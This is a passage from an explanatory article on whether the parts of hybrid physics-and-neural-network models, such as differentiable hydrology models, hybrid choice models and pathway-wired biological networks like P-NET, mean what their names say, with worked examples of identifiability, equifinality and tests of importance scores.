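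The network receives the weather and 35 facts about each basin, including its slope, soil and land cover, and returns values for β and the other parameters. Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so training compares only the final streamflow with observations and passes the error back through the HBV equations to the network. To allow this, the researchers programmed the equations so that software could compute how a small change in each parameter would alter the flow. They call the result a *differentiable* model.

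A *mass-conserving perceptron* applies the same bookkeeping to a single node of a network. The node holds water, and its trained weights determine only the shares that flow out, evaporate and stay. These shares always add up to one, so no choice of weights can create or destroy water.

Feng and colleagues trained their model on 15 years of data from 671 American basins and tested it on the next 15 years. They scored its streamflow predictions as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observed flow, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. They also compared the model's values for evaporation from soil and plants, and for the share of streamflow that comes from groundwater, with separate estimates. The model was not trained on either quantity.

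| Model | Streamflow score | Correlation, groundwater share | Correlation, evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HBV equations, parameters from a network | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.788 |
| Modified equations, constant parameters | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| Modified equations, two parameters change daily | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.848 |
| Black-box network | 0.72 | not available | not available |

(Streamflow and evaporation figures are medians over the basins. The black-box network is an LSTM, a type that carries information from one day to the next.)

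The hybrid model almost matched the black box and produced a full account of where the water went, but the evidence for that account is weaker. The groundwater estimates used to check it came from streamflow records, which the model was trained to reproduce, and Feng and colleagues say the agreement is unsurprising. The evaporation estimates are more independent because they use satellite data, but they are the output of another model. The paper reports no comparable check of the hybrid model's soil moisture calculations.

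A model can also balance the water correctly but divide it wrongly among evaporation, streamflow and storage. If rain gauges miss a tenth of the rain, the model must take the missing water from at least one of these. The balance can even be wrong for the whole basin. Many of the worst results came from the northern Great Plains, where the researchers suspect that basin boundaries are inaccurate and that groundwater crosses them.

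### How much freedom can the equation survive?

Letting the parameters change every day improved streamflow predictions but weakened the equation's constraint on the network. In the example above, with the soil half full, β = 0.15 would send 18 of the 20 millimetres towards the river, while β = 4 would send only about 1. A network that can set β to any value each day can therefore produce almost any runoff, and the equation adds little except the rule that water must not disappear.

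Feng and colleagues warn that the model might become another black box if every parameter could change daily. They let only two parameters vary, and the streamflow score rose by just 0.02, so the predictions still depended mostly on the equations.

Hydrologists might learn something about rivers from the daily β values the network learned, which were highest in October and lowest in March or April. The lower values made runoff easier in late winter. The researchers think that groundwater builds up over the winter and increases runoff, an effect that HBV leaves out. Plants might also explain the pattern, since they intercept more water in the warm season. The cause has not yet been established.

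### Coefficients, functions and amounts of water

The three models make different things readable:

| Model | What a person can read | What stays inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| L-MNL | One coefficient for each feature in the formula | How all other features affect the choice |
| TasteNet-MNL | The coefficients for any described traveller | Why this traveller gets these coefficients |
| Differentiable HBV | Daily amounts of water in each store and flow | Why a basin gets its parameters |

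L-MNL's coefficients are the easiest results to report, and the usual statistical methods give them margins of error. TasteNet-MNL needs a plot for each question, such as how the value of time changes with income for a male commuter in his forties, and the answer may differ for another person. In both models, some inputs affect the prediction through a neural network. Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira (2021), in *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings*, call earlier hybrids of this kind at best partly interpretable. Their model learns to represent each category, such as "business trip", as one number per travel option, then uses these numbers in an ordinary formula with a coefficient for every input.

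However simple the model is, a hydrologist can check its water amounts against measurements, for example by comparing its soil moisture with readings from a sensor in the ground. Researchers have to infer a value of time from choices because no instrument measures it, so a wrong formula can affect both the estimate and the test of it.

### What if somebody changes the inputs?

Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, raise an objection that applies even to stable and readable coefficients. Choice models describe relationships in observed data, but planners want to know what will happen when they change something, and the effect of a change can differ from the observed relationship.

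One reason is hidden common causes, like the unrecorded state of repair in the house-price example. Yun and colleagues also point out that a change in one characteristic can alter others, as when some people buy cars because their incomes rise. If we raise income in a model but leave car ownership unchanged, the model predicts the choices of richer people who have not bought cars. L-MNL and TasteNet-MNL both do this because neither relates income to car ownership.

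Yun and colleagues train a choice model together with a causal graph of travellers' characteristics. For a survey from Seoul, the graph has arrows from income and from having a driving licence to car ownership. To simulate a rise in income, the model first updates the characteristics that income affects, such as car ownership, and then recalculates the choices. It predicted 58.4% of the choices in that survey correctly, about the same as plain logit (58.3%) and a black-box network (59.3%).

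The objection is strong for income, age and other personal characteristics. It is weaker for the times and prices in an experiment such as the Seoul survey, because the researchers set these, so no hidden trait of the traveller could have influenced them. People may still choose differently in a survey than at a station. The objection applies more strongly to hydrological parameters, because the network learns the effect of land cover by comparing different basins, and forested basins may also have different soils and weather. Its parameters for a basin with less forest may therefore not describe a forested basin after its trees are cut down.

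Learning the graph from data does not fully solve the problem, because the direction of each arrow also depends on assumptions. The method, applied to travel records from London, drew an arrow from having a driving licence to having an age-based fare discount. Having a licence does not affect who qualifies for the discount, and Yun and colleagues advise against interpreting that arrow as causal.

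## Can one module take over another's mechanism without hurting the fit?

L-MNL keeps time and cost out of its neural network so that the network can't absorb their effects, but this protection is incomplete if the network's other inputs carry almost the same information. The wiring determines which inputs a module receives. Whether the uniqueness claim holds, meaning that the data determine what the module computes from those inputs, also depends on how closely the inputs of different modules are related and how flexible the modules are.

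### How much does a wrong split cost?

Let x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95, and let y = x₁. The second feature has no effect at all. One module receives x₁ and the other receives x₂, so the correct model has f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0. Suppose that training instead gives half of the credit to each feature. The error is then

x₁ − (½x₁ + ½x₂) = ½(x₁ − x₂)

and its variance is

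¼ × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.025

Since y has a variance of 1, the model still explains 97.5% of it while attributing half of the effect to x₂, which has no effect on y. In general, attributing a share s of the effect to x₂ reduces the explained variance by 0.1 × s². For a share of one fifth, the reduction is only 0.4 percentage points.

With unlimited noise-free data, training could still find the correct split, because every other split has a slightly higher error. Real data are noisier. If y also contains random noise with variance 1 and there are 100 observations, the standard error of the coefficient of x₂ in an ordinary regression is about

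1 / √(100 × (1 − 0.95²)) = 0.32

An estimate of 0.5 is then only 1.6 standard errors from the true value of zero, so it could easily arise by chance. With uncorrelated inputs, the standard error would be 0.1. Reaching that precision with the correlated inputs takes about ten times as much data. If the correlation is exactly 1, as in the town where every plot is twice the floor area, more data of the same kind doesn't help.

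Some common training settings even favour the wrong split. *Weight decay*, for example, penalises the squares of the weights. Two weights of ½ have squares that add up to ½, whereas a single weight of 1 has a square of 1, so the penalty is smaller when two modules share an effect than when one module produces all of it.

### When uncorrelated inputs are not independent

Flexible modules can also exchange effects when their inputs have no correlation. *Concurvity*, a term that Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1989, means that there are functions g₁ to g_p, not all constant, for which

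g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_p(x_p) = constant

in every case in the data. Adding g₁ to the first module, g₂ to the second and so on then changes no prediction once the model's constant makes up the difference.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with x₁ = Z and x₂ = |Z|, where Z follows a bell curve around zero. Their correlation is zero, because the positive and negative values of x₁ cancel out. A designer who checks for strong correlations between feature groups, as Sifringer and colleagues advise, would find none here. But if y = x₂, the modules f₁ = t|x₁| and f₂ = (1 − t)x₂ fit perfectly for any number t. When Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model on such data, the outputs of its two modules had a correlation of 0.92, so the modules largely duplicated each other.

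Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of |correlation between f_i and f_j|

The average covers all pairs of modules, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the outputs are uncorrelated, concurvity is impossible. If uncorrelated functions g₁ to g_p add up to a constant, the covariance of g₁ with their sum is zero. This covariance also equals the variance of g₁, because g₁ is uncorrelated with the other functions. So g₁ must be constant, and so must the others. In the example with Z and |Z|, the penalty reduced the correlation between the modules from 0.92 to −0.03.

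The penalty makes the split more definite, but it can also make it wrong. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, so that both features matter equally, and their correlation is again 0.95. The correct modules are strongly correlated, so the penalty counts against them. A model that ignores x₂ and uses 1.95x₁ avoids the penalty and leaves only 2.5% of the variance unexplained, so it drops a real mechanism with the same loss of fit as the earlier model that invented one.

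Siems and colleagues saw this kind of selection. With two identical inputs, the penalised model used one or the other, depending on the random starting weights. With a correlation of 0.9, it was more likely to choose the feature that mattered. They then trained models of California house prices from 60 different starts, with and without the penalty. Without it, the contributions of two correlated features, population and number of households, largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of correlated features varied a lot between runs. The penalty made both contributions small and the importance of most features more consistent. It had almost no effect on how the models used median income, which has little correlation with the other features.

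The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. The importance scores for longitude and latitude also fell into two clusters, because the penalty encouraged the model to rely on one of the two coordinates. Mostly ignoring the other makes the explanation simpler but probably worse, since both are needed to locate a house. Which coordinate the model relied on depended on the starting weights, so the scores for these features were still not unique.

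### How a network duplicates an equation

The problem arises more directly when a hybrid model's network receives the same quantities as its equation. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (Kon, de Vos and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model for a hospital machine that rotates an X-ray source and detector around a patient. The model calculates the motor voltage needed for a planned movement. A physical equation covers inertia, gravity and damping, and a neural network adds the effects of friction and a cable that pulls on the machine. The network's inputs are position, velocity, acceleration and direction of movement.

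Consider only the damping term, which is a coefficient d times the velocity v. If g is the network's output, then for any number δ

d × v + g = (d − δ) × v + (g + δ × v)

The network receives v and can supply the extra δ × v, so every value of d fits equally well. The same is true of β_time when L-MNL's network also receives travel time. The network can compensate for changes in the equation's other terms in the same way.

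For example, suppose the velocities at three moments are (1, 2, 2) and the required voltages are (4, 3, 4). One training run might return d = 2 and a network that outputs (2, −1, 0). Another might return d = 0.5 and a network that outputs (3.5, 2, 3). Both reproduce the voltages exactly, although the damping value from the second run is a quarter of the value from the first.

To choose between such solutions, Kon and colleagues split the network's output into a part that the equation could have produced by changing its coefficients and a remainder at right angles to it. The squared error determines the remainder, but it depends only on the sum of the first part and the equation's own output. Their penalty therefore applies only to the first part. In the example, the equation can produce any multiple of (1, 2, 2). The multiple contained in (3.5, 2, 3) is

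(3.5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (1² + 2² + 2²) = 13.5 / 9 = 1.5

which is exactly the damping missing from the second run. For (2, −1, 0) the result is zero, so the penalty selects the first run.

On the real machine, the penalty reduced the typical size of the network's output from 1.410 volts to 0.325, while the error of the whole model changed little, from 0.046 volts to 0.038. The equation alone had an error of 0.321 volts, so a network that supplies only what the equation misses should have an output of about that size, as this one did with the penalty. Without the penalty, the network's output was more than four times as large, and most of it offset or duplicated the equation.

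The coefficients can still be wrong. In the example, the true damping might be 1, with friction adding (3, 1, 2), because (1, 2, 2) + (3, 1, 2) also equals (4, 3, 4). Friction is then partly proportional to velocity, and the penalty assigns that part to damping, giving d = 2. Giving the equation everything it can express makes the split unique, much as purification does for overlapping modules, but this rule is a convention, not a finding from the data.

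### What if the equation is nonsense?

In the hydrological models, the network supplies the equations' parameters instead of adding to their result, so it can take over the equations' role by changing the parameters from day to day. Feng and colleagues warned about this and let only two parameters vary. In *To bucket or not to bucket*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) let all the parameters vary and then deliberately damaged the equations.

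Their data came from CAMELS-GB, which has records from 671 river basins in Great Britain. They trained on 1980 to 1997 and tested on 1998 to 2008. Their black-box baseline was an LSTM that received daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed facts about each basin. Before comparing it with anything else, they checked that it nearly matched published results for British and American rivers.

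They then used an LSTM of the same design to supply daily parameters for three sets of equations. The first was SHM, a slightly altered version of HBV with five water stores and eight parameters. The second was a single bucket, with

outflow = water in the bucket / k

and a second parameter that scales evaporation. The network could set k anywhere between 1 and 500. A bucket containing 100 millimetres can therefore release anything from 0.2 to 100 millimetres in a day, so the equation hardly restricts the network beyond requiring it to account for the water.

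The third version, which the researchers called "NonSense", sends water first through the slow groundwater store, then a faster store, and then into the soil, which is roughly the reverse of what happens when it rains.

The table gives median scores over 669 basins. The streamflow score is the one Feng and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect. The last column compares each hybrid's soil water with an outside estimate of soil moisture that was not used to train the hybrids.

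| Equations | Streamflow, equations alone | Streamflow, with LSTM | Correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM only) | – | 0.87 | 0.90 |

With a network controlling each model, the single bucket predicted streamflow slightly better than the full SHM. The nonsensical equations, also controlled by a network, did better than SHM without one, both in the median and in 60% of the basins. During training, the delays in the first two NonSense stores fell to the lowest values allowed, so water passed through them as quickly as possible and they were almost switched off.

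The results were similar in 60 basins with little human influence, where the LSTM and the single-bucket hybrid both scored 0.88, the SHM hybrid 0.87 and NonSense 0.82. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using streamflow scores to decide which equations describe a basin best. Their advice undermines the common argument that a good score confirms the science in a hybrid model.

The equations did restrict the network in one respect. The SHM hybrid did worse than predicting the average flow in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone. Most of those 44 basins were also among the worst for SHM without a network. The researchers suspect errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to correct such errors, but the hybrid can't because it has to account for every millimetre of recorded water.

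### Did the soil store still represent soil?

The SHM hybrid's result on soil moisture is less convincing than it first looks. Its soil store had a correlation of 0.86 with the outside estimate without any training on soil moisture, but it correlated even more closely (0.96) with the soil store of SHM without a network. The network seems to have changed this part of the equations very little.

However, NonSense reached a correlation of 0.85 with the soil at the wrong end of the model, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a model has the right structure. The researchers explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. The outside estimate, from the ERA5-Land dataset, is itself calculated rather than measured, as Acuña Espinoza and colleagues acknowledged in the journal's open review.

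One referee called correlation a very weak measure for seasonal data. A simple calculation supports this. If soil moisture rose and fell in a smooth yearly cycle, a model that was always 30 days late would still have a correlation of

cos(360° × 30 / 365) = 0.87

with the truth. That is higher than any of the three hybrids managed. A better test would remove the average seasonal pattern first and compare what remains, such as the response to an unusually dry month.

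The LSTM's figure of 0.90 comes from an earlier study by Lees and colleagues, who trained a simple additional model, called a probe, to estimate soil moisture from the LSTM's internal numbers. Unlike the hybrid, this method needs some soil-moisture data for training, but it shows that models without named parts can also provide access to unobserved quantities.

Changes in the parameters may be more informative than the soil store. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that if the equations described a basin perfectly, the network would not need to change their parameters. In one basin, the parameters mostly followed the seasons, which could reflect real changes in the soil. In another, most of them changed rapidly, and the network raised the streamflow score from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the improvement in the first basin. The researchers conclude that the network was compensating for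 something the equations lacked. They say that flexible parameters "partially" compromise the physical interpretation of the model. In the open review, they wrote that the single-bucket hybrid behaves as a variant of an LSTM and reveals nothing extra about the hydrological system.

### Ten models that agree, and ten that do not

Hydrologists call it *equifinality* when models with different internals reproduce the observations equally well. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* that the obvious test for equifinality can give misleading results. The test is to train a model several times with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the starting weights, and compare the internals.

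H2CM is a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles. Water returns from land to the air in three ways: plants release it through their leaves (transpiration), it evaporates from the soil, and it evaporates from wet leaves before reaching the ground. The training data contain the total of these three flows but not the individual amounts. They also include snow, runoff, changes in stored water and several measures of plant growth and carbon exchange, so the model is fitted to far more than streamflow.

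The researchers trained ten copies of the model with different seeds, and transpiration's share of the total varied by only about 3 percentage points (0.031) between them. From this result alone, a reader would probably conclude that the data determine the share quite precisely.

They then trained ten copies together. Each training step combined a part that reduces the prediction error with a part that moves a copy's average transpiration away from that of its nearest neighbours. Their method, NANO, removes from the second part any component that would change the prediction error, at least for small steps. It also limits the length of that part, because larger steps could still worsen the fit. The table compares NANO with seeds alone and with two older ways of combining training goals. The errors are on test data, and all figures are averages over three repetitions of the experiment.

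| Training | Median error | Error of the worst copy | Range of the transpiration share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 1.919 | 2.130 | 0.031 |
| Pushed apart with NANO | 1.876 | 2.034 | 0.491 |
| Pushed apart with PCGrad | 1.887 | 2.163 | 0.621 |
| Pushed apart with Bloop | 2.135 | 2.429 | 0.340 |

With NANO, the range in transpiration's share of the water grew to 49 percentage points, as if one copy put the share at 30% and another at 79%, and the fit did not get worse. Average total evaporation varied about as much across these copies as across those trained with seeds alone, so water had shifted between the three parts without changing the total much.

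A much simpler model shows how runs with different seeds can give similar answers even when the data don't determine the answer. Let T be transpiration and E all other evaporation, and suppose the only observation is that T + E = 1. The squared error is (T + E − 1)², and its slope is the same with respect to T and E. Each training step therefore changes both by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Training that starts from T = 0.02 and E = 0 ends at T = 0.51 and E = 0.49, and swapping the starting values swaps the results. A hundred runs with small random starting values would all put transpiration near 50% because of those starting values and the training procedure, although any share from 0 to 100% fits the observation perfectly.

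H2CM is much more complicated, and Gikalo and colleagues do not establish that this happened there. They do point out the underlying condition, which is that the main loss does not distinguish between copies that agree on the total but disagree on its parts.

Their study covers one model and one internal quantity. The error in the table combines all the types of observation, so a copy could fit one type slightly worse and another better. The evaporation check used averages, so a copy might still get the timing of evaporation wrong. However, the method pushes only neighbouring copies apart, so the researchers regard the range as a lower bound.

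van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, state the general rule for groups of models that fit equally well. Disagreement between them is strong evidence that the data do not determine the answer, while agreement is only weak evidence that they do. Overlaying the curves of retrained additive models, or retraining the rogue-wave modules and plotting each one, can therefore refute the uniqueness claim but can't establish it. The same limit applies to retraining tests of biological networks.

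All the models in a group may also share a mistake. van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure and compared several sets of inputs for predicting its effect. The set with the best fit included a variable that depends on two unrecorded factors, one related to the dose and one to the blood pressure. Including it created a false association between dose and pressure, so the model predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure. Retraining the model with new seeds would probably give the same wrong answer, because the mistake is in the choice of inputs.

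### Limiting the network

The simplest remedy is to limit the patterns each module can produce. NeuralProphet, a forecasting program, adds a daily cycle and a weekly cycle, each made of waves of different frequencies. By default, the weekly module can use only waves that repeat up to three times a week, and the daily module only waves that repeat at least seven times a week, so neither can produce the other's waves. Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves in each module. The weekly module could then produce waves that repeat seven times a week, which are daily waves, and the two modules developed large patterns that cancelled each other out. The default setting avoids this but fitted their example data poorly.

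Hydrologists limit the network by restricting each parameter to a plausible range. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that they needed these ranges to get a working model at all. The results from NonSense show that the ranges aren't enough to prevent the network from taking over the role of the equations.

A designer can also choose the size of the network by checking how well the data determine its weights. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) write small networks out as explicit formulas and calculate a confidence interval for every weight. For a simulated oscillator, their procedure selected a network with 32 parameters, compared with 1,362 in a published design. From a new starting position, the small network's error was about 4%, while the large one's was 12% to 14%.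 The small network also had a different training procedure, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Their most useful result came from varying the data in a hybrid version of the same problem. When all the data came from one experiment, the widest confidence interval was 881% of the estimated value. Using the same amount of data from two experiments with different starting positions reduced it to 278%. Removing small and uncertain weights reduced it further to 84%, but part of that improvement is automatic, because a weight fixed at zero no longer has a confidence interval.

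A network that is too limited creates the opposite problem. If it can't represent friction, the equation's coefficients will absorb some of it, just as leaving out the product distorted the plain logit model's coefficients. How flexible the network should be depends on how complicated the missing effect is, which is usually unknown.

Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, criticise earlier methods for restricting the network without addressing why its part of the model is not identifiable. Their example is a pendulum with a known equation for gravity and a network for damping and outside forces. Along with each recording, their model receives a few others produced by the same process, which help determine what the network should represent. They prove that this makes the model identifiable under certain assumptions, including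 one about the statistical distribution of the network's hidden quantities. The method requires recordings that can be grouped by the process that produced them.

### Training the equation first

Another approach is to fit the equation alone, freeze its coefficients and then train the network on the remaining error. The network can't take over the equation's mechanism because the coefficients are already fixed. If the equation is linear in its coefficients, this gives the same answer as Kon and colleagues' penalty at full strength. In the three-moment example, fitting the equation alone gives d = 2, and the network is trained on the remainder (2, −1, 0).

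It therefore has the same weakness. If the true damping is 1, the first stage still returns 2, and the network cannot correct it. L-MNL's coefficients likewise stayed at their plain logit values when Sifringer and colleagues trained the model in stages.

Whether joint or staged training is better depends on the inputs. When the equation and the network have separate and only weakly related inputs, joint training can correct the coefficients. When they share inputs, joint training leaves the coefficients arbitrary, while staged training or a penalty at least gives a reproducible answer. That is useful to an engineer who needs a stable baseline for detecting collisions, one of the uses Kon and colleagues have in mind, but it is not enough for a scientist who wants to know the damping.

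### Measuring the hidden quantity

Penalties and training schedules select one of the solutions that fit the data, whereas measuring the internal quantity can rule solutions out. In the simple evaporation model, a single reliable measurement of T = 0.6 also determines E. In a global model, transpiration measurements from a limited number of places would help only as far as the network generalises correctly to other places, but they would at least show that some of the ten copies are wrong.

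The measurement has to distinguish between the candidate models. Soil moisture correlations could not distinguish SHM from NonSense, and another model's output may share their errors. It therefore helps to find where the fitted models disagree before deciding what to measure. Van Aalst and colleagues recommend designing experiments this way and note that domain experts are best placed to do it because they know which interventions are feasible and which instruments are reliable.

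Changing the system is often more informative than observing it for longer. An engineer could attach a known weight to the X-ray machine, refit the model and check whether the estimated mass rises by the same amount. If the network accounts for the extra weight instead, the coefficient called "mass" does not measure mass. This tests directly whether the coefficient represents its intended mechanism, and the engineer doesn't need to know the machine's true mass beforehand.

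### Reporting a range

When modellers can neither measure nor experiment, they can report every answer that the well-fitting models give. Gikalo and colleagues provide a practical way to find extreme answers. Training their ten copies took about 12 hours on ten graphics processors, compared with 9 hours for ten copies that differed only in their random seeds. To find a range for another quantity, such as groundwater, modellers have to run the search again with that quantity as the target.

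Van Aalst and colleagues advise reporting the range of the prediction that matters for a decision, such as the response to a planned treatment, rather than the range of each parameter. Parameters can vary widely without affecting that prediction. They also recommend varying the inputs and the wiring wherever these are uncertain, since a range from models that share the same wiring leaves out any error in that wiring.

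A range of 49 percentage points is too wide to answer most questions about transpiration, but it is more useful than the 3-point range across seeds, which would have given a hydrologist little reason to measure transpiration.

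## Do nodes named after genes and pathways mean what their names say?

Biologists have built networks with thousands of named parts, compared with the handful of named stores in the hydrologists' hybrid models. In a *visible neural network*, each hidden node stands for a gene or a *pathway*, a group of molecules that work together on a task such as repairing DNA. A database of known relations determines which nodes connect. After training, researchers compute an importance score for every node and treat the highest-scoring genes and pathways as clues to the disease they are studying. These scores partly reflect the data, but they also depend on how the network is wired, and even randomly wired networks can produce convincing lists of genes.

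### From a database to a wiring mask

DCell (Ma and colleagues, 2018) made the idea popular. It uses a yeast cell's genes to predict how well the cell grows, and its nodes follow the Gene Ontology, a catalogue in which small biological systems form part of larger ones. Each system gets six nodes, and extra outputs let every level of the hierarchy contribute to the loss (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025, *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*). DrugCell later extended the design to predict how cancer cells respond to drugs.

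*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-NET, the best-known medical example. P-NET distinguishes primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that resist hormone treatment. For each gene, three inputs record whether the gene is mutated, present in extra copies or lost in the tumour. These inputs feed one node named after the gene. Gene nodes feed pathway nodes, and nodes for small pathways feed nodes for larger ones, with the connections taken from the Reactome database.

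The researchers turn the database into a table M with a 1 for every listed relation and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose that "DNA repair" contains genes A and B, while "cell division" contains B and C:

| | DNA repair | Cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 0 |
| Gene B | 1 | 1 |
| Gene C | 0 | 1 |

A layer then computes

output = tanh((M ∘ W)ᵀx + b)

where x holds the values of the genes, W the weights and b the constants. The symbol ∘ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of M, the same masking that kept the estate agent's modules apart. The function tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1.

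With this masking, P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million. Most of the reduction comes from the first layer, where each of roughly 9,000 genes has three connections instead of about 28,000.

Each node's name correctly describes which genes feed into it. The node "DNA repair", for example, depends only on genes that Reactome places in that pathway or its sub-pathways. But pathways overlap, and when a gene belongs to two of them, training can credit its effect to either one.

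### What P-NET found in the laboratory

Elmarakeby and colleagues trained and tested P-NET on 1,013 tumours, 333 of them resistant and the rest primary. It reached an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen resistant tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The researchers scored the nodes with DeepLIFT, which compares the output for a patient with the output for a reference input and divides the difference among the nodes of a layer. Each node's share is its score. The researchers then summed each node's scores over the test patients and took the absolute value. AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to be involved in metastatic prostate cancer, ranked near the top. MDM4 also ranked near the top, which was less expected. Its protein blocks p53, the tumour-suppressing protein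 that TP53 encodes.

In an earlier screen, prostate cancer cells were forced to overproduce the products of 17,255 gene sequences, and extra MDM4 made the cells more resistant to the drug enzalutamide. When the team disabled MDM4, the viability of four types of prostate cancer cell fell by about 50% to 80% after 12 days. A drug that blocks MDM4 and the related MDM2 worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene, as one would expect if MDM4 acts by blocking p53.

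This is good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer cells, but weaker evidence that P-NET's scores are reliable. In the experiments that disabled a gene, the control was a gene that human cells don't have rather than a human gene with a low score, so they don't show whether high-scoring genes matter more often than low-scoring ones. Extra copies of MDM4 were also clearly more common in resistant tumours, and a simple count would have shown this without a network. The experiments all concern a gene, so they don't test whether a pathway node tracks the activity of its pathway.

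### Fifty retrainings and two kinds of fake data

Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied three tests to P-NET's scores in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023). Fortelny and Bock had already developed such tests for *knowledge-primed neural networks*, which are visible networks whose nodes represent signalling proteins and other regulators.

The published node scores came from a single random seed. The researchers reproduced them, then retrained P-NET 50 times with other seeds. Accuracy stayed about the same, as did many node scores, but a considerable number of scores changed. For example, in each of the two highest layers, the top node of the published network ranked second in the retrained ones.

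A second model, DTox, did much worse. It uses a network of proteins and pathways to predict whether chemicals are toxic. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained it, the correlation between the scores of two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some runs ranked the nodes in almost the opposite order to others. They recommend averaging the scores over many runs. This makes the reported scores steadier, but readers shouldn't trust an explanation that comes from averaging two opposite ones.

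Next, they replaced the patients' data with artificial inputs. Every gene in every resistant tumour was now mutated and had extra copies, and every gene in every primary tumour was normal. Any single gene was therefore enough to predict the tumour type perfectly, and nothing in the data made one gene or pathway more important than another. P-NET still gave some nodes much higher scores than others, and the same nodes scored high in run after run, so the differences could only come from how the network's nodes were connected.

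The third test kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random. There was nothing to learn, so the AUC on test data fell to about 0.5. The importance scores were again similar across runs and about as large as those obtained with the real labels. Across all nodes, their correlation with the scores from the real labels was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from the artificial inputs.

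The higher figure for shuffled labels makes sense, because that test keeps the real inputs. Whatever the labels are, a frequently mutated gene can contribute more than one that almost never mutates. The shuffled-label test therefore measures the combined effect of the wiring and the mutation rates, while the test with artificial inputs isolates the effect of the wiring.

### Why do well-connected nodes score high?

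A pathway node with 100 genes can contribute far more to a prediction than one with 5, even if every gene carries the same perfect signal and either pathway could make the prediction alone. If all gene weights start out equal, the larger pathway's sum is 20 times as large. Training changes the weight from each pathway to the output in proportion to the pathway's value, so this weight also grows 20 times as fast for the larger pathway. If the gene weights stay fixed and the output weights start at zero, the larger pathway ends up contributing 20 × 20 = 400 times as much. P-NET's random starting weights and the limits on its nodes' outputs should reduce the imbalance.

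With shuffled labels, large pathways have a different advantage. In a linear regression on n patients, k unrelated and irrelevant genes explain on average a share of about

k / (n − 1)

of the variation in the training labels, purely by chance. With 800 patients, 5 genes explain 0.6% and 100 genes explain 12.5%. A node that can draw on more genes can fit more accidents.

A pathway node with only two sub-pathways below it may still receive information from 1,000 genes, so the number of direct connections does not capture this advantage. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore calculated each node's *reachability*, the number of nodes with a path to it, and its *betweenness*, the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Both correlated strongly with the importance scores, while the number of direct connections correlated more weakly.

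Elmarakeby and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They divided a node's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. The high correlations remained after this adjustment, which affects only extreme cases and counts only direct connections.

Every gene node has exactly three inputs, so the imbalance among gene nodes must come from their output connections. A gene that belongs to many pathways has many routes to the prediction. TP53 is one such gene, and biologists have long known that it turns up in all kinds of network analyses.

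### Subtracting the background

Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct the scores by treating the shuffled-label scores as background. They adjust the scores so that every run has the same distribution, average each node's scores separately for real and shuffled labels, and subtract the shuffled-label average from the real-label average. A positive difference means that the node is more important than expected from its position and mutation rate.

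After the correction, AR stood out even more clearly. AR encodes the receptor for male hormones, which drive prostate cancer. MDM4 also kept a positive score, in agreement with the laboratory results, but TP53's score became negative.

TP53 still appears to matter in metastatic prostate cancer, since Elmarakeby and colleagues cite it as an established driver. A gene can be both well connected and important. The first step of the correction also gives the real and shuffled scores the same total, so if some nodes come out positive, others must come out negative.

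The researchers then trained P-NET on four cancers separately (lung, breast, colorectal and prostate), again to recognise metastasis. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it, so much of the similarity had come from the background. Without the correction, a doctor might have concluded that all four cancers spread by similar mechanisms.

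The corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, but they could still be wrong, because four lists of random numbers would also have correlations near zero. The test shows that the method removes something the cancers have in common. The only sign that the remaining signal is meaningful is its agreement with known biology for AR and MDM4.

### What happens when the wiring is random?

Another way to test the names is to replace the connections taken from the database with random ones. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 published models that use pathways, apparently including P-NET. They kept the number of connections per node the same, so a node called "DNA repair" received as many genes as before, but an arbitrary set of them. They trained each version 20 times on different splits of the data.

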